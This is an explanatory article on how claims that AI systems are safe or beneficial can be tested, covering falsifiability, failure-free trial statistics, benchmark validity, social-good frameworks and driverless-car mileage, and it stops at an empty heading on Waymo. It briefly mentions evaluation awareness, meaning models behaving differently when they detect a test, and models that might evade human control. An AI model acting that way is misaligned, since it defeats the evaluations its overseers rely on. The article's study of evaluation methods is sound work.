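# Testing whether AI systems are safe or beneficial

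## What it takes to test a claim of safety or benefit

AI companies often describe their systems as safe and good for their users. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) observes that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat those evaluations as their main evidence. Whether the evaluations deserve that trust depends a good deal on exactly what the company has claimed.

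A safety claim is a statement that a given system, in a given use, causes harm no more often or no more severely than a stated limit. A benefit claim is a statement that people are better off with the system than they would have been without it. Researchers test both with old and well-understood statistical and experimental methods, many of them borrowed from medicine and reliability engineering. These methods only work on a claim that could turn out to be false.

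### From a slogan to a testable claim

Suppose a company claims that its assistant is safe, but the assistant once told a user to take a double dose of a painkiller. The company could answer that the user phrased the question badly, that an older version was running that day, or that an assistant that makes one error in millions of conversations is still safe. Any of these answers might be reasonable. But if the company can always give one of them, no observation can count against its claim.

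A testable claim specifies in advance the system, the use, the harm, the limit and the period it covers. For example, a company might claim that when adults ask version 3 of its assistant about over-the-counter medicines through its app between January and June, the assistant will give advice that two pharmacists judge dangerous in no more than 1 conversation in 1,000. The claim could also include a comparison rate, meaning how often the harm occurs without the system. In this example, the limit is the rate at which the staff of a pharmacy telephone line give such advice. The claim could be refuted by transcripts showing that the assistant gave dangerous advice more often than the limit allows.

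Real claims are usually specific in some respects and vague in others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers model wordings for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One wording is that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents in approved business settings. This specifies the system and the use but not the limit for what counts as acceptably safe, and the paper intends it only as a placeholder for more specific claims underneath. Another is that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on relevant misuse benchmarks, which becomes testable once someone lists the benchmarks.

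Data alone cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark score, which is descriptive, from the claim that a model is "safe enough", which is normative. Transcripts can show how often an assistant gives dangerous advice, but people have to decide whether a rate of 1 in 1,000 is tolerable, and they should decide before they see the score.

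### One failure against many successes

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a statement belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable, meaning that experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this standard, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because no weather could contradict it. "This assistant is safe when used responsibly" comes close to being unfalsifiable if the company calls every use that ends in harm irresponsible. Popper admitted that anyone can rescue a theory this way, by changing a definition or adding an assumption after the fact, and he proposed that empirical method should forbid it. Pre-registration, in which researchers fix their prediction and analysis plan before seeing the data, is a practical way to enforce that rule.

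Popper also pointed out an asymmetry between refuting a universal claim and proving one. If the claim is that the assistant *never* recommends a dangerous dose, one genuine transcript of such a recommendation refutes it, but a million harmless transcripts do not prove it, since the next one may be the exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* stresses that Popper recognized refutation is messier in practice than in logic, because an apparent counterexample may itself be a mistake. The pharmacist may have misread the transcript, or the screenshot may be fake, so careful testers reproduce a failure before they count it.

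A single failure can refute a universal claim, but not a claim about a rate. "No more than 1 in 1,000" permits some failures, and strictly speaking, no finite number of failures refutes it. An assistant that errs in 1 conversation in 1,000 could, by very bad luck, err in each of its first fifty. To test a rate claim, people decide in advance to treat a result as evidence against the claim if the claim makes that result very improbable. The same approach can also produce evidence for a rate claim, which it can never do for a universal claim. A long record without failures would be very improbable if the failure rate were high, so it supports a low upper limit on the rate, at a stated confidence level.

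### What a clean record supports

Suppose the assistant causes harm in a fraction p of conversations, and that one conversation has no bearing on the next. The chance that a conversation passes harmlessly is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them in a row do so is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with confidence C, testers need a run long enough to push that chance down to 1 − C. Solving for n gives the rule for failure-free tests:

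n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, apply the same rule to miles driven by autonomous cars. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p takes n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) trials without a failure. The numerator is about −3 and, for small p, the denominator is about −p, so n is about 3/p. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the observations, is about 3/n.

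Doctors have used the shortcut for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to keyhole surgery during a boom, when surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. A complication that has not happened yet may still happen, and 3/n gives the highest risk that is still plausible after n operations without one.

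If the medicines assistant gives no dangerous answers in 1,000 conversations, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At that rate, a million conversations a day would include 3,000 dangerous answers. The claim above set its limit at 0.1%, so this result does not establish it. An assistant that erred in exactly 0.1% of conversations would have a 37% chance of completing the test without an error, and one that erred twice as often would have a 14% chance.

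| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free trials needed, 95% confidence | Failure-free trials needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

If a system gave dangerous answers in 0.1% of conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would have less than a 2% chance of producing four or more. Four dangerous answers would therefore be good grounds for rejecting a claim that the rate is 0.1% or lower. Three or fewer would leave the question open, so a test of this size can't confirm the claim.

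Kaur calculates how much evidence a clean result and a single failure each provide, and the answer complicates Popper's picture. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, one twice the other, in a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. Even a single failure favours the lower rate, because about five would be expected under the higher one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which is almost no evidence. A single failure then favours the higher rate, and is stronger evidence than a clean result would be. With 520 prompts, a failure becomes the stronger evidence of the two when the higher rate is below roughly 1 in 750. Testers can therefore learn something useful about common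 harms from benchmarks of ordinary size, but very little about rare ones.

These calculations assume that trials are independent and drawn from real use, and AI tests often break both assumptions. If a thousand conversations come from asking 50 questions 20 times each, in the worst case they amount to only 50 independent trials, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

Asking each question only once can mislead, because a language model samples its answers and may respond differently the next time. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two small open models on 5,694 safety prompts, first 5 times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The overall share of unsafe responses barely changed, going from 7.50% to 7.54% for one model and staying at 0.63% for the other. But among the prompts that had produced no failure in 5 tries, 16.0% failed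 at least once in the longer run for the first model, and 3.8% for the second. Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate well, but not to reliably identify which prompts were dangerous. Similarly, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single try with Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, matched the majority verdict of 20 tries on only 92.5% of prompts.

The other condition is harder to meet. If the company's staff wrote the 1,000 questions, the 0.3% bound holds only for questions that staff write. Real users misspell drug names, leave out their other medicines and argue with the answer. Even if the questions come from real users, a model may behave differently in the test if it can detect that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

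In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Strigini (2025) adds that the inference assumes neither the system nor its use changes. A model update or a new group of users breaks that assumption. Testers also have to notice the harm. When a study reports "zero events", *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If the two pharmacists catch only half of the dangerous answers, the bound should be 0.6% instead of 0.3%.

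Testers can get more evidence by using skilled attacks as well as by running more prompts. Kaur imagines an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 benchmark prompts without a harmful response, for a harm that occurs at a rate of 0.1%. These figures are illustrative, and the real success rates would be difficult to measure because a tester would need some models already known to be safe and others known to be unsafe.

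### Why a benefit claim needs a comparison

A claim that an AI system is beneficial compares what happened when someone used it with what would have happened without it, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose someone asks an assistant about a headache, follows its advice and feels better by evening. The headache might have gone away anyway, and nobody can observe how the same person would have felt that day without the assistant.

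A safety claim also needs a control group when the harm can occur without the system. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in which the researchers planned to follow 1,250 patients. If they had seen no liver problems, the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of patients would have given an upper bound of 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases in such a group regardless of the drug. Because a raw count could not show whether the drug was safe, they added a control group of similar size.

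Choosing the control group is the hard part. People who choose to use an AI tool may be richer, healthier or more motivated than people who don't, and any of these differences could explain a better outcome. Comparing the same people before and after they start using the tool can't separate its effect from the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. A randomised trial avoids both problems by randomly choosing who gets the tool. The two groups are then alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the difference between their outcomes estimates the tool's effect.

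Suppose 1,000 pupils enter such a trial, 500 with an AI tutor and 500 without, and 350 of the tutored pupils pass an exam compared with 320 of the others. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 11.8. Because the interval is just above zero, the result narrowly supports a claim that the tutor raises the pass rate, but it is not consistent with a claim that the tutor raises it by 15 points.

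The result is an average for the pupils who took part, over the length of the trial, and may hide pupils whom the tutor held back. A trial large enough to show a benefit may also show little about safety. If none of the 500 tutored pupils came to serious harm, the upper bound on the rate of such harm is still 0.6%. The pass rate is also a proxy outcome, an easily measured substitute for what people care about, which here is learning. Kaur recalls that medicine came to accept a proxy as support for a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the people concerned.

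### Whether the test matches the claim

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by Olawale Salaudeen, Anka Reuel, Angelina Wang and Sanmi Koyejo, breaks it into three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? The guide distinguishes criteria, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which a test can measure directly, from constructs, such as intelligence, which it cannot. A good arithmetic score is evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but only weak evidence that it is intelligent.

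The guide's main example is GPQA, a respected benchmark of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Companies have cited results of this kind as proof of "graduate-level reasoning". GPQA tests whether a model can pick the right option from a short list, which it could do by reasoning, by recall or by eliminating the implausible options. The guide objects to inferring graduate-level reasoning from the score, not to the benchmark itself. A model may well reason at that level, and other evidence may show that it does, but the GPQA score alone would not establish it.

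Stanford HAI applies the questions mainly to claims about capability and notes that they extend to claims about risk. For example, a company might report that its model refused 99% of the harmful requests in a benchmark and conclude that the model is safe for teenagers. The benchmark tests refusals of openly harmful requests, but a lonely fifteen-year-old who talks to the model every night for months may never make a request that it ought to refuse, so the benchmark does not measure the harm that parents would worry about most.

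### What the word "safe" applies to

There is a more basic disagreement about whether "safe" can describe an AI model at all. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on an internet forum, argues that the word means nothing without a standard that the system could fail. It gives the example of a metal rod, which engineers rate for a certain load, duration and temperature range. The same rod can pass for one application and fail for another. Language models have no such rating. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, checks for known kinds of failure, but the essay argues that there is no agreed line between pass and fail for any particular use.

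In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that a rod holds up a car equally well whether or not anybody has written a standard for it. Another said that there is no official standard for grizzly bears, yet people talk sensibly about when a bear is safe. A third argued that if skilled testers try and fail to make a model do something dangerous, this is some evidence of safety, with or without a standard. The essay's writer conceded the point about wording and agreed that some things are safe despite our ignorance. The essay's complaint was about people who call a system safe without any idea of what they would call unsafe.

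In that narrower form the position is hard to dispute, and it is close to Popper's demand. An *agreed* standard, however, is more than the statistics require. A tester can use any definition of harm and any limit, provided somebody fixes them before the test. Agreement matters because without it every company picks its own limit, and two products both labelled "safe" may have passed quite different tests.

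In *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model, so with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question by examining the model alone. Their clearest example is phishing, where a fraudulent email lures the reader to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary note about a deadline with a link in it. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor would have evaluators measure marginal risk instead, which is the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

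Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse, and they concede that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Cullen's point is about where to put safeguards, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of it and still keep their view of where to test.

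Some risks are not tied to any one use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts traditional safety engineering, which judges a driverless car on particular roads in particular weather, with work on the most capable general models, which asks whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. If a model cannot do such a thing, that holds in every setting. But one reproduced success refutes the claim that it cannot, while Kaur calculates that when successes would be rare, a string of failed attempts provides almost no evidence for it.

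## Frameworks for socially beneficial AI and the demand for falsifiable requirements

Some AI projects set out to do good directly, and this work is usually called AI for social good. Researchers have built systems that predict septic shock in hospital patients, plan patrols against poachers and identify pupils who may drop out of school. In *How to Design AI for Social Good*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2020) propose seven factors that every such project should consider. The first is falsifiability, which means that designers should state a system's most important requirements so that a test could show it does not meet them.

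The paper starts from the premise that good intentions have led to some avoidable failures. IBM trained its cancer software on synthetic patient records and relied on US medical protocols, and doctors rejected it after it suggested wrong treatments. Some successes were due to luck. Another IBM system, designed to identify biological mechanisms, helped engineering students solve design problems, a benefit nobody had planned or could reliably repeat.

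Floridi and colleagues define AI for social good as the design, development and deployment of AI systems in ways that prevent, mitigate or resolve problems affecting human life or the natural world, or that enable "socially preferable and/or environmentally sustainable developments". The first half requires results, so a project that aims to reduce poaching but fails would not qualify under it. The second half is looser, because "socially preferable" does not specify whose preferences count.

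To identify the factors, they searched five literature databases between October 2018 and May 2019 and collected 27 projects, some successful and some not. They then picked seven as the most representative, partly for their potential to corroborate the factors. Cases picked that way can illustrate the factors, but testing them would require comparing projects that followed the factors with similar projects that didn't, which the paper doesn't do.

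The seven factors are:

1. Falsifiability and incremental deployment. Designers identify requirements that a test could refute, and test them in steps from the laboratory to the outside world.
2. Safeguards against the manipulation of predictors. People who know what a model looks at can game it, as when a teacher inflates maths grades so that fewer pupils appear to be at risk. Designers should also beware of acting on mere correlates of a problem.
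3. Receiver-contextualised intervention. A system should interrupt people only when it matters, and let them ignore or change its advice. One program reminds people with cognitive disabilities to take their medication, accepts a refusal and asks again later.
4. Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes. Explanations should use concepts that the recipient finds familiar, and people should by default be able to find out what a system is for.
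5. Privacy protection and data subject consent. Designers should respect whatever level of consent applies to the data. A project that monitored hand-washing in hospitals used depth images, which do not identify people, instead of ordinary video.
6. Situational fairness. Designers should remove variables that could bias a decision and are irrelevant to it, but keep them where inclusion or safety requires it. A virtual teaching assistant congratulated men who said they were expecting a baby and ignored women who said the same.
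7. Human-friendly semanticisation. People should keep the job of deciding what things mean. A program may predict how a court will interpret the word "violation", but it should not define the word for judges.

Some of these factors conflict. For example, hiding how a model works makes it harder to game, but also makes it harder for the people affected to spot a mistake. Floridi and colleagues therefore warn against using the factors as a checklist, and they let designers leave one out for a clear and morally defensible reason. But they consider falsifiability essential for every conceivable project of this kind.

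### Critical requirements

A critical requirement is a condition without which a system could not or should not operate. The paper's main example is safety. For the medication program, one critical requirement might be that it never prompts a patient to take a second dose after the patient has reported taking the first.

The paper argues for testable requirements on the grounds that a system is trustworthy only if it will very probably do good, or at least do no harm, which depends on whether it meets its critical requirements. If no observation could reveal that the system fails one of them, nobody can check whether it meets that requirement, so nobody should call the system trustworthy.

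A system with untestable requirements may still be safe, but the argument puts the burden of proof on the designer. That seems right for something like the medication program, whose users can't easily check it themselves.

Designers may not be able to meet the burden without testing in the field. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that software has a certain property, or run it through many simulated situations. Floridi and colleagues consider both methods useful, but both rest on assumptions about the world that may be wrong.

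Their example is PAWS, a program that uses game theory to plan foot patrols against poachers. Its developers originally assumed fairly flat ground without serious obstacles. According to *Deploying PAWS to Combat Poaching*, its routes could be hard to follow in complex terrain. In *Deploying PAWS*, Fang, Nguyen and colleagues (2016) describe how they worked with two conservation organisations and professional patrol teams and added terrain features such as ridgelines as they moved the program towards regular use.

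This is a good example of field testing, but an odd one for a discussion of safety. The program failed the requirement that rangers be able to walk its routes. It has to meet that requirement to be useful, but the requirement is fairly weak, since routes that rangers can walk may still not save any tigers.

The paper divides testing and deployment into four parts. Developers first make sure that the most critical requirements are falsifiable. They then test these requirements in safe, protected settings. If the system meets them in a small number of settings, developers move to wider ones or add less critical requirements. Throughout, they are ready to halt or modify the deployment if something goes wrong. The paper cites Germany's approach to driverless cars, in which manufacturers test limited autonomy in special zones before they try higher levels.

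The paper gives no numbers for how much testing is enough before the next step. A few successes prove little. If a system passes all of ten independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

The paper is also slightly inconsistent about what passing a test means. Floridi and colleagues conclude that, because nobody can test a system in every possible context, we can know when a system is untrustworthy but never that it is trustworthy, which is Popper's asymmetry again. Yet they also describe testing as a way of raising "levels of trustworthiness", which would be impossible if passing a test provided no support at all. The statistics of failure rates offer a way to resolve this, because each trial without a failure slightly lowers the upper confidence bound on the failure rate.

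Test results may also stop applying if the system changes after the test. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users as it talked to them and was soon repeating their offensive language, so any tests Microsoft had run before the launch were of a different system from the one people were using. Developers face a milder version of this when they modify a deployed system in response to a problem. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, which adopts the seven factors as norms for designers, mentions monitoring throughout a product's life as one kind of norm that AI calls for.

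### An example: flood warnings

Suppose a river authority wants to send residents flood warnings by text message, using a model that predicts water levels from rainfall and upstream gauges. The authority might begin with three critical requirements.

The model should give at least six hours' warning of at least 90% of floods. The authority has records of 40 past floods that it kept out of the training data. If the model misses eight or more of them, the authority should reject the claim that it meets the requirement, because a model that did would miss that many at most about 4% of the time. If the model misses none, the authority can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 7%, at least for floods like those in the records. One to seven misses would not settle whether the model meets the requirement.

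The system should also alert the duty officer within ten minutes whenever a gauge stops reporting. An engineer can test this by unplugging a gauge and waiting. The requirement allows no exceptions, so one reproducible failure shows that the system doesn't meet it.

Finally, at least 80% of households in the flood zone should receive and understand a warning within 30 minutes. The authority can hold a drill and survey 200 households chosen at random. If fewer than 150 received the warning in time and understood it, that is evidence against the claim that the system meets the requirement, since a system that did would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

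The authority would first test the model in the laboratory, using the old floods and the unplugged gauges. During the next rainy season, the model would run without sending messages while forecasters compared its predictions with what the river did and with their own predictions. One district would then receive the messages, with the existing sirens still in place. Districts with steeper valleys, where water rises faster, would come later. The authority would also decide in advance when to suspend the expansion, for example after any missed flood or after three false alarms in a month.

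Floods are rare, so a season of silent running might include one or none, and most of the evidence for the 90% requirement would still come from old records. Floridi and colleagues warn about relying on prior information in this way, and they note that supervised machine learning inherently does so, since its models learn from past examples. A new dam or heavier storms could make the next flood unlike any of the 40 in the records.

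A system could pass all of these tests and still make no difference if, for instance, everyone already leaves when the sirens sound. To test for a benefit, the authority could choose at random which districts get the messages first and compare how many households in each group reached safety before the water arrived. Companies often report figures that are much easier to obtain. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) gives "forecasting floods for 700 million people" as an example of AI tackling major problems. That figure is the number of people the forecasts cover, and it doesn't show how many left their homes in time.

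### What would count as failure under other frameworks

Other frameworks can be compared by asking what someone would have to observe to conclude that a system had failed them.

*AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) condenses 47 principles from six earlier documents into five. Four come from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. The fifth is explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and hold someone responsible for it. The paper also makes 20 recommendations, mostly for European policymakers.

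In the same year, Google published seven principles for its own work, beginning with "Be socially beneficial", and called them "concrete standards". In February 2025 it replaced them with a shorter text, *AI Principles*.

In *AI for social good*, Tomašev, Cornebise and colleagues (2020) drew up ten guidelines for collaborations between AI researchers and organisations such as charities, after discussions at a seminar for both groups. Most concern how to run a project, for example by keeping expectations realistic, preferring simple solutions and building trust. The fourth is that goals should be clear and well-defined.

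The engineering association IEEE (2020) issued standard 7010, a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being. *IEEE 7010* (2020), an introductory article, describes the standard as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI. According to a separate article by IEEE, the standard gives engineers a list of well-being indicators that go beyond economic measures such as GDP.

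| Framework | What it asks of a system or project | What would show failure |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and colleagues, seven factors | Falsifiable critical requirements, tested in widening steps | A test in which the system does not meet a stated requirement |
| *AI4People* | Promote well-being, dignity and a sustainable planet | Nothing definite until somebody develops the metrics that the paper recommends |
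| Google, 2018 | Benefits that Google believes will substantially exceed foreseeable risks | Evidence that Google did not believe it; for the prohibited uses, a product of the prohibited kind |
| Google, 2025 | Likely benefits that substantially outweigh foreseeable risks | Harms that were foreseeable and that likely benefits did not outweigh, if someone fixes how to weigh them |
| Tomašev and colleagues | A correct metric and a minimum viable performance for each goal | A result below the minimum |
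| IEEE 7010 | A positive effect on human well-being | Lower well-being among people affected than among comparable people without the system |

*AI4People* does badly in this comparison partly because it addresses governments more than designers. Several of its recommendations would supply the missing tests. It calls for agreed metrics of trustworthiness, methods for assessing whether projects are socially preferable, and special zones for testing AI systems. It also proposes a European agency, perhaps modelled on the one for medicines, to evaluate AI products scientifically, and a system for monitoring products after release, as regulators do with drugs.

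Google's 2018 principle was hard to falsify because it depended on what the company believed. Google promised to proceed "where we believe that the overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks", so if a product did terrible harm, the company could say it had sincerely believed the benefits would be greater. The revised text improves on this by dropping "we believe" and adding a commitment to "measuring the tangible outcomes of our work". But "likely" and "foreseeable" still refer to what the company could have expected in advance, so a bad outcome alone would not show that it had broken the principle.

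The revision also removed the part of the 2018 text that outsiders could check most easily. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports the removal of a passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had ruled out, among other things, weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people. A contract to build such a weapon would have shown that Google had broken this pledge, with no need to weigh benefits against risks.

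Google announced the change in a post, *Responsible AI*, noting that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. It also argued that democracies should lead in AI development amid global competition. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) criticised the new language as vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance. Google may have had good reasons to change its policy, but it is harder to show that the company has broken the new one.

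The guidelines of Tomašev and colleagues come closest to a usable test, because a project can fail to reach a minimum viable performance. One of their cases shows that an early test can take little work. Shaqodoon, an organisation that collects voice messages from Somali citizens about local infrastructure projects, hoped to use AI to find the complaints among them. It expected to have up to 80,000 recordings for developing a model, but a check done before any model was built found only 72 with good labels in an accessible format, which was too few.

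Amnesty International and the company Element AI studied abuse of women on Twitter with help from more than 6,500 volunteers. They also tested whether a model could detect abusive tweets automatically. They concluded that it might help human moderators, but rejected the stronger claim that it was ready to work without supervision.

IEEE 7010 addresses benefit most directly because it concerns people's well-being. However, it is hard to attribute changes in well-being to an AI system, since well-being also varies with jobs, illness and the season.

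### Who decides what counts as good

An essay published by the AI Now Institute argues that definitions of AI for social good tend to ignore how projects affect disadvantaged groups. The intended beneficiaries are usually not the people who pay for the system, so the risk is high that it will not meet their needs. The essay also describes these projects as products of larger economic and political forces. Some of the research on them has corporate funding. *Designing AI for Social Good* (Cowls, King and colleagues), an earlier version of the seven-factor paper, discloses support from Google UK, Facebook and a public research council. The paper's arguments may still be sound, but this funding is a reason to ask whether a different set of factors would have been less convenient for the companies.

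Floridi and colleagues say they do not offer a way to sort projects into good and bad, and they call such a simple division reductive and subjective. They think balancing the factors should probably involve many people's views, and they leave most of the details to later research.

People can test a claim without agreeing on what "good" means if they name the outcome and the people concerned. In the flood drill, an overall success rate of 80% could hide a rate of 40% among residents who don't read the language of the messages. If the authority sets a separate requirement for those residents, the drill can reveal the kind of neglect that worries AI Now. But someone has to think of listing them beforehand, because the drill can't identify which groups need a separate requirement.

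A second objection is that a system can satisfy every requirement and still do no good. The framework presents its factors as necessary but not sufficient. Its summary table links falsifiability to non-maleficence, and the framework treats beneficence as a precondition for any project of this kind. In effect, designers must make refutable claims about harm, while the benefit is assumed. This is a strange gap in a framework for social good, but it would be easy to fill. The framework's definition of a critical requirement covers anything without which a system should not operate, and for an anti-poaching program that could well include reducing poaching.

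Even a measured benefit would not settle whether to deploy a system. Floridi and colleagues point out that something other than AI may solve the problem better. No trial can refute the judgement that a harm is ethically intolerable, and Cowls and colleagues note in a footnote that such a harm could make a project wrong even if the project does more good than harm.

Consent and fairness can be tested in part. In 2017 the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that a London hospital trust had broken data protection law when it gave patient records to Google DeepMind for work on detecting kidney injury. The Commissioner's finding that patients had not received adequate information about the use of their data was factual, and it showed that the project had failed a requirement. During the 2014 Ebola outbreak, privacy and other concerns delayed the release of phone records that might have helped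 epidemiologists track the disease. Researchers could have estimated how much the records would help, but people still had to decide whether that justified using them without consent.

The easiest part of fairness to test is whether a system works equally well for different groups. *Bias in AI systems*, a review from January 2026, notes that under-representing a group in training data leads to systematic gaps in performance, especially in vision and language tasks. A tester can measure such a gap and compare it with a limit. But situational fairness sometimes requires different treatment, as when software gives extra help to people with impaired sight, so the tester must also judge which differences are legitimate. The seventh factor is even harder to test, because it is not obvious what measurement would show that a program had reduced people's ability to give meaning to things.

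### Whether projects measure their effects

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) found that many studies did not even use measures suited to their field, such as how well a model's shortest list of at-risk pupils matches the pupils who later drop out. Almost no studies went beyond using such measures. According to the survey, even a field trial without randomisation is much better than testing an algorithm on data alone.

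Five years later, Wilder and Zhou (2025) made much the same complaint in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, arguing that researchers tend to treat deployment as the end of the work and do not evaluate its results rigorously. Wilder had worked on a project that taught homeless young people about HIV, one of the seven representative projects in the 2020 paper. Wilder and Zhou partly blame incentives, because major conferences favour papers that both introduce a new method and deploy it, but do not always require good evidence that the deployment helped anyone.

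They recommend different standards for different kinds of deployment. A pilot is a small early trial that shows whether a system is workable and what goes wrong. It should stay flexible, which makes it a poor way to measure effects. This advice needs some care when applied to Floridi and colleagues' early steps. Developers should set the safety requirements before a pilot starts. The pilot can show that rangers can't walk a route, but its success is not evidence that poaching fell.

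Wilder and Zhou prefer randomised trials for testing claims about effects. Researchers should pre-register these trials and check that each is large enough to detect a plausible effect. They should also justify any proxy outcome. For example, health projects often measure whether people engage with messages instead of whether their health improved, because the app already records engagement. If a system affects a whole school or hospital, researchers may have to randomise schools or hospitals instead of individuals, which usually makes the trial harder to run.

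When researchers cannot randomise, they often compare results before and after launch. Suppose a food charity fills 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% of its volunteer shifts in four successive quarters, then introduces an AI scheduler and fills 74%, 75%, 76% and 77% in the next four. The average rises from 66% to 75.5%, but it would have risen to 82% if the earlier trend had continued, so the scheduler may have made things worse. Wilder and Zhou use a similar hypothetical case to recommend that researchers at least report the trend before launch. Projecting that trend forward, a method called interrupted time series analysis, assumes that the trend would have continued. In this example it could not have continued for long, because a charity cannot fill more than 100% of its shifts.

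They also want researchers to compare complex models with very simple ones, such as a prediction from a single variable. In several recent studies, the simple models did about as well. For the flood system, the simple model might be a rule that sends a warning whenever the upstream gauge passes a fixed level. If the rule worked as well as the AI model, the warnings might still save lives, but that benefit could not be credited to the use of AI.

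Wilder and Zhou avoid criticising particular projects and do not count how many lack a proper evaluation. Their paper is an informed opinion about the field, and the size of the problem remains uncertain. *Impact Matters!* (2026) also finds that projects do not sufficiently evaluate their actual impact. It presents an audit method that its researchers plan to apply to 15 projects. How much they can check will depend partly on whether the projects give them access to models and data.

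## Driverless cars: a safety claim tested by miles driven

Unlike most AI projects for social good, driverless cars have large, comparable records of harm. US regulators require companies to report their robotaxis' crashes, and the police have recorded human drivers' crashes for decades. Researchers can therefore test the claim that driverless cars hurt people less often per mile than human drivers do. In 2016, four years before the robotaxi company Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, Kalra and Paddock worked out how many miles such a test would take.

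### How many miles are enough

In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock first asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. The rule for failure-free tests gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

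That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within 20%. At 95% confidence, an estimate based on x deaths has a margin of error of about 1.96/√x of the rate, so a 20% margin requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number.

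Showing that the cars are safer than people is harder still. If λ₀ is the human death rate and λ₁ is the cars' lower rate, the number of miles needed is:

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For cars that are 20% safer, n is about 11 billion miles, and for cars that are 5% safer, it is 215 billion. Smaller improvements take far more miles to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

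| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Kalra and Paddock thought that even their estimate of billions of miles was optimistic, because the formula treats human drivers' injury and death rates as known and fixed. Many injuries go unreported, and the death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so the human rate could change while the cars were being tested. They concluded that no developer could establish safety by test-driving before release, and recommended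 simulation and other supplementary tests, pilot studies, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in. On their figures, most of the evidence about deaths can only come from cars already in public use.

### Waymo's record, city by city

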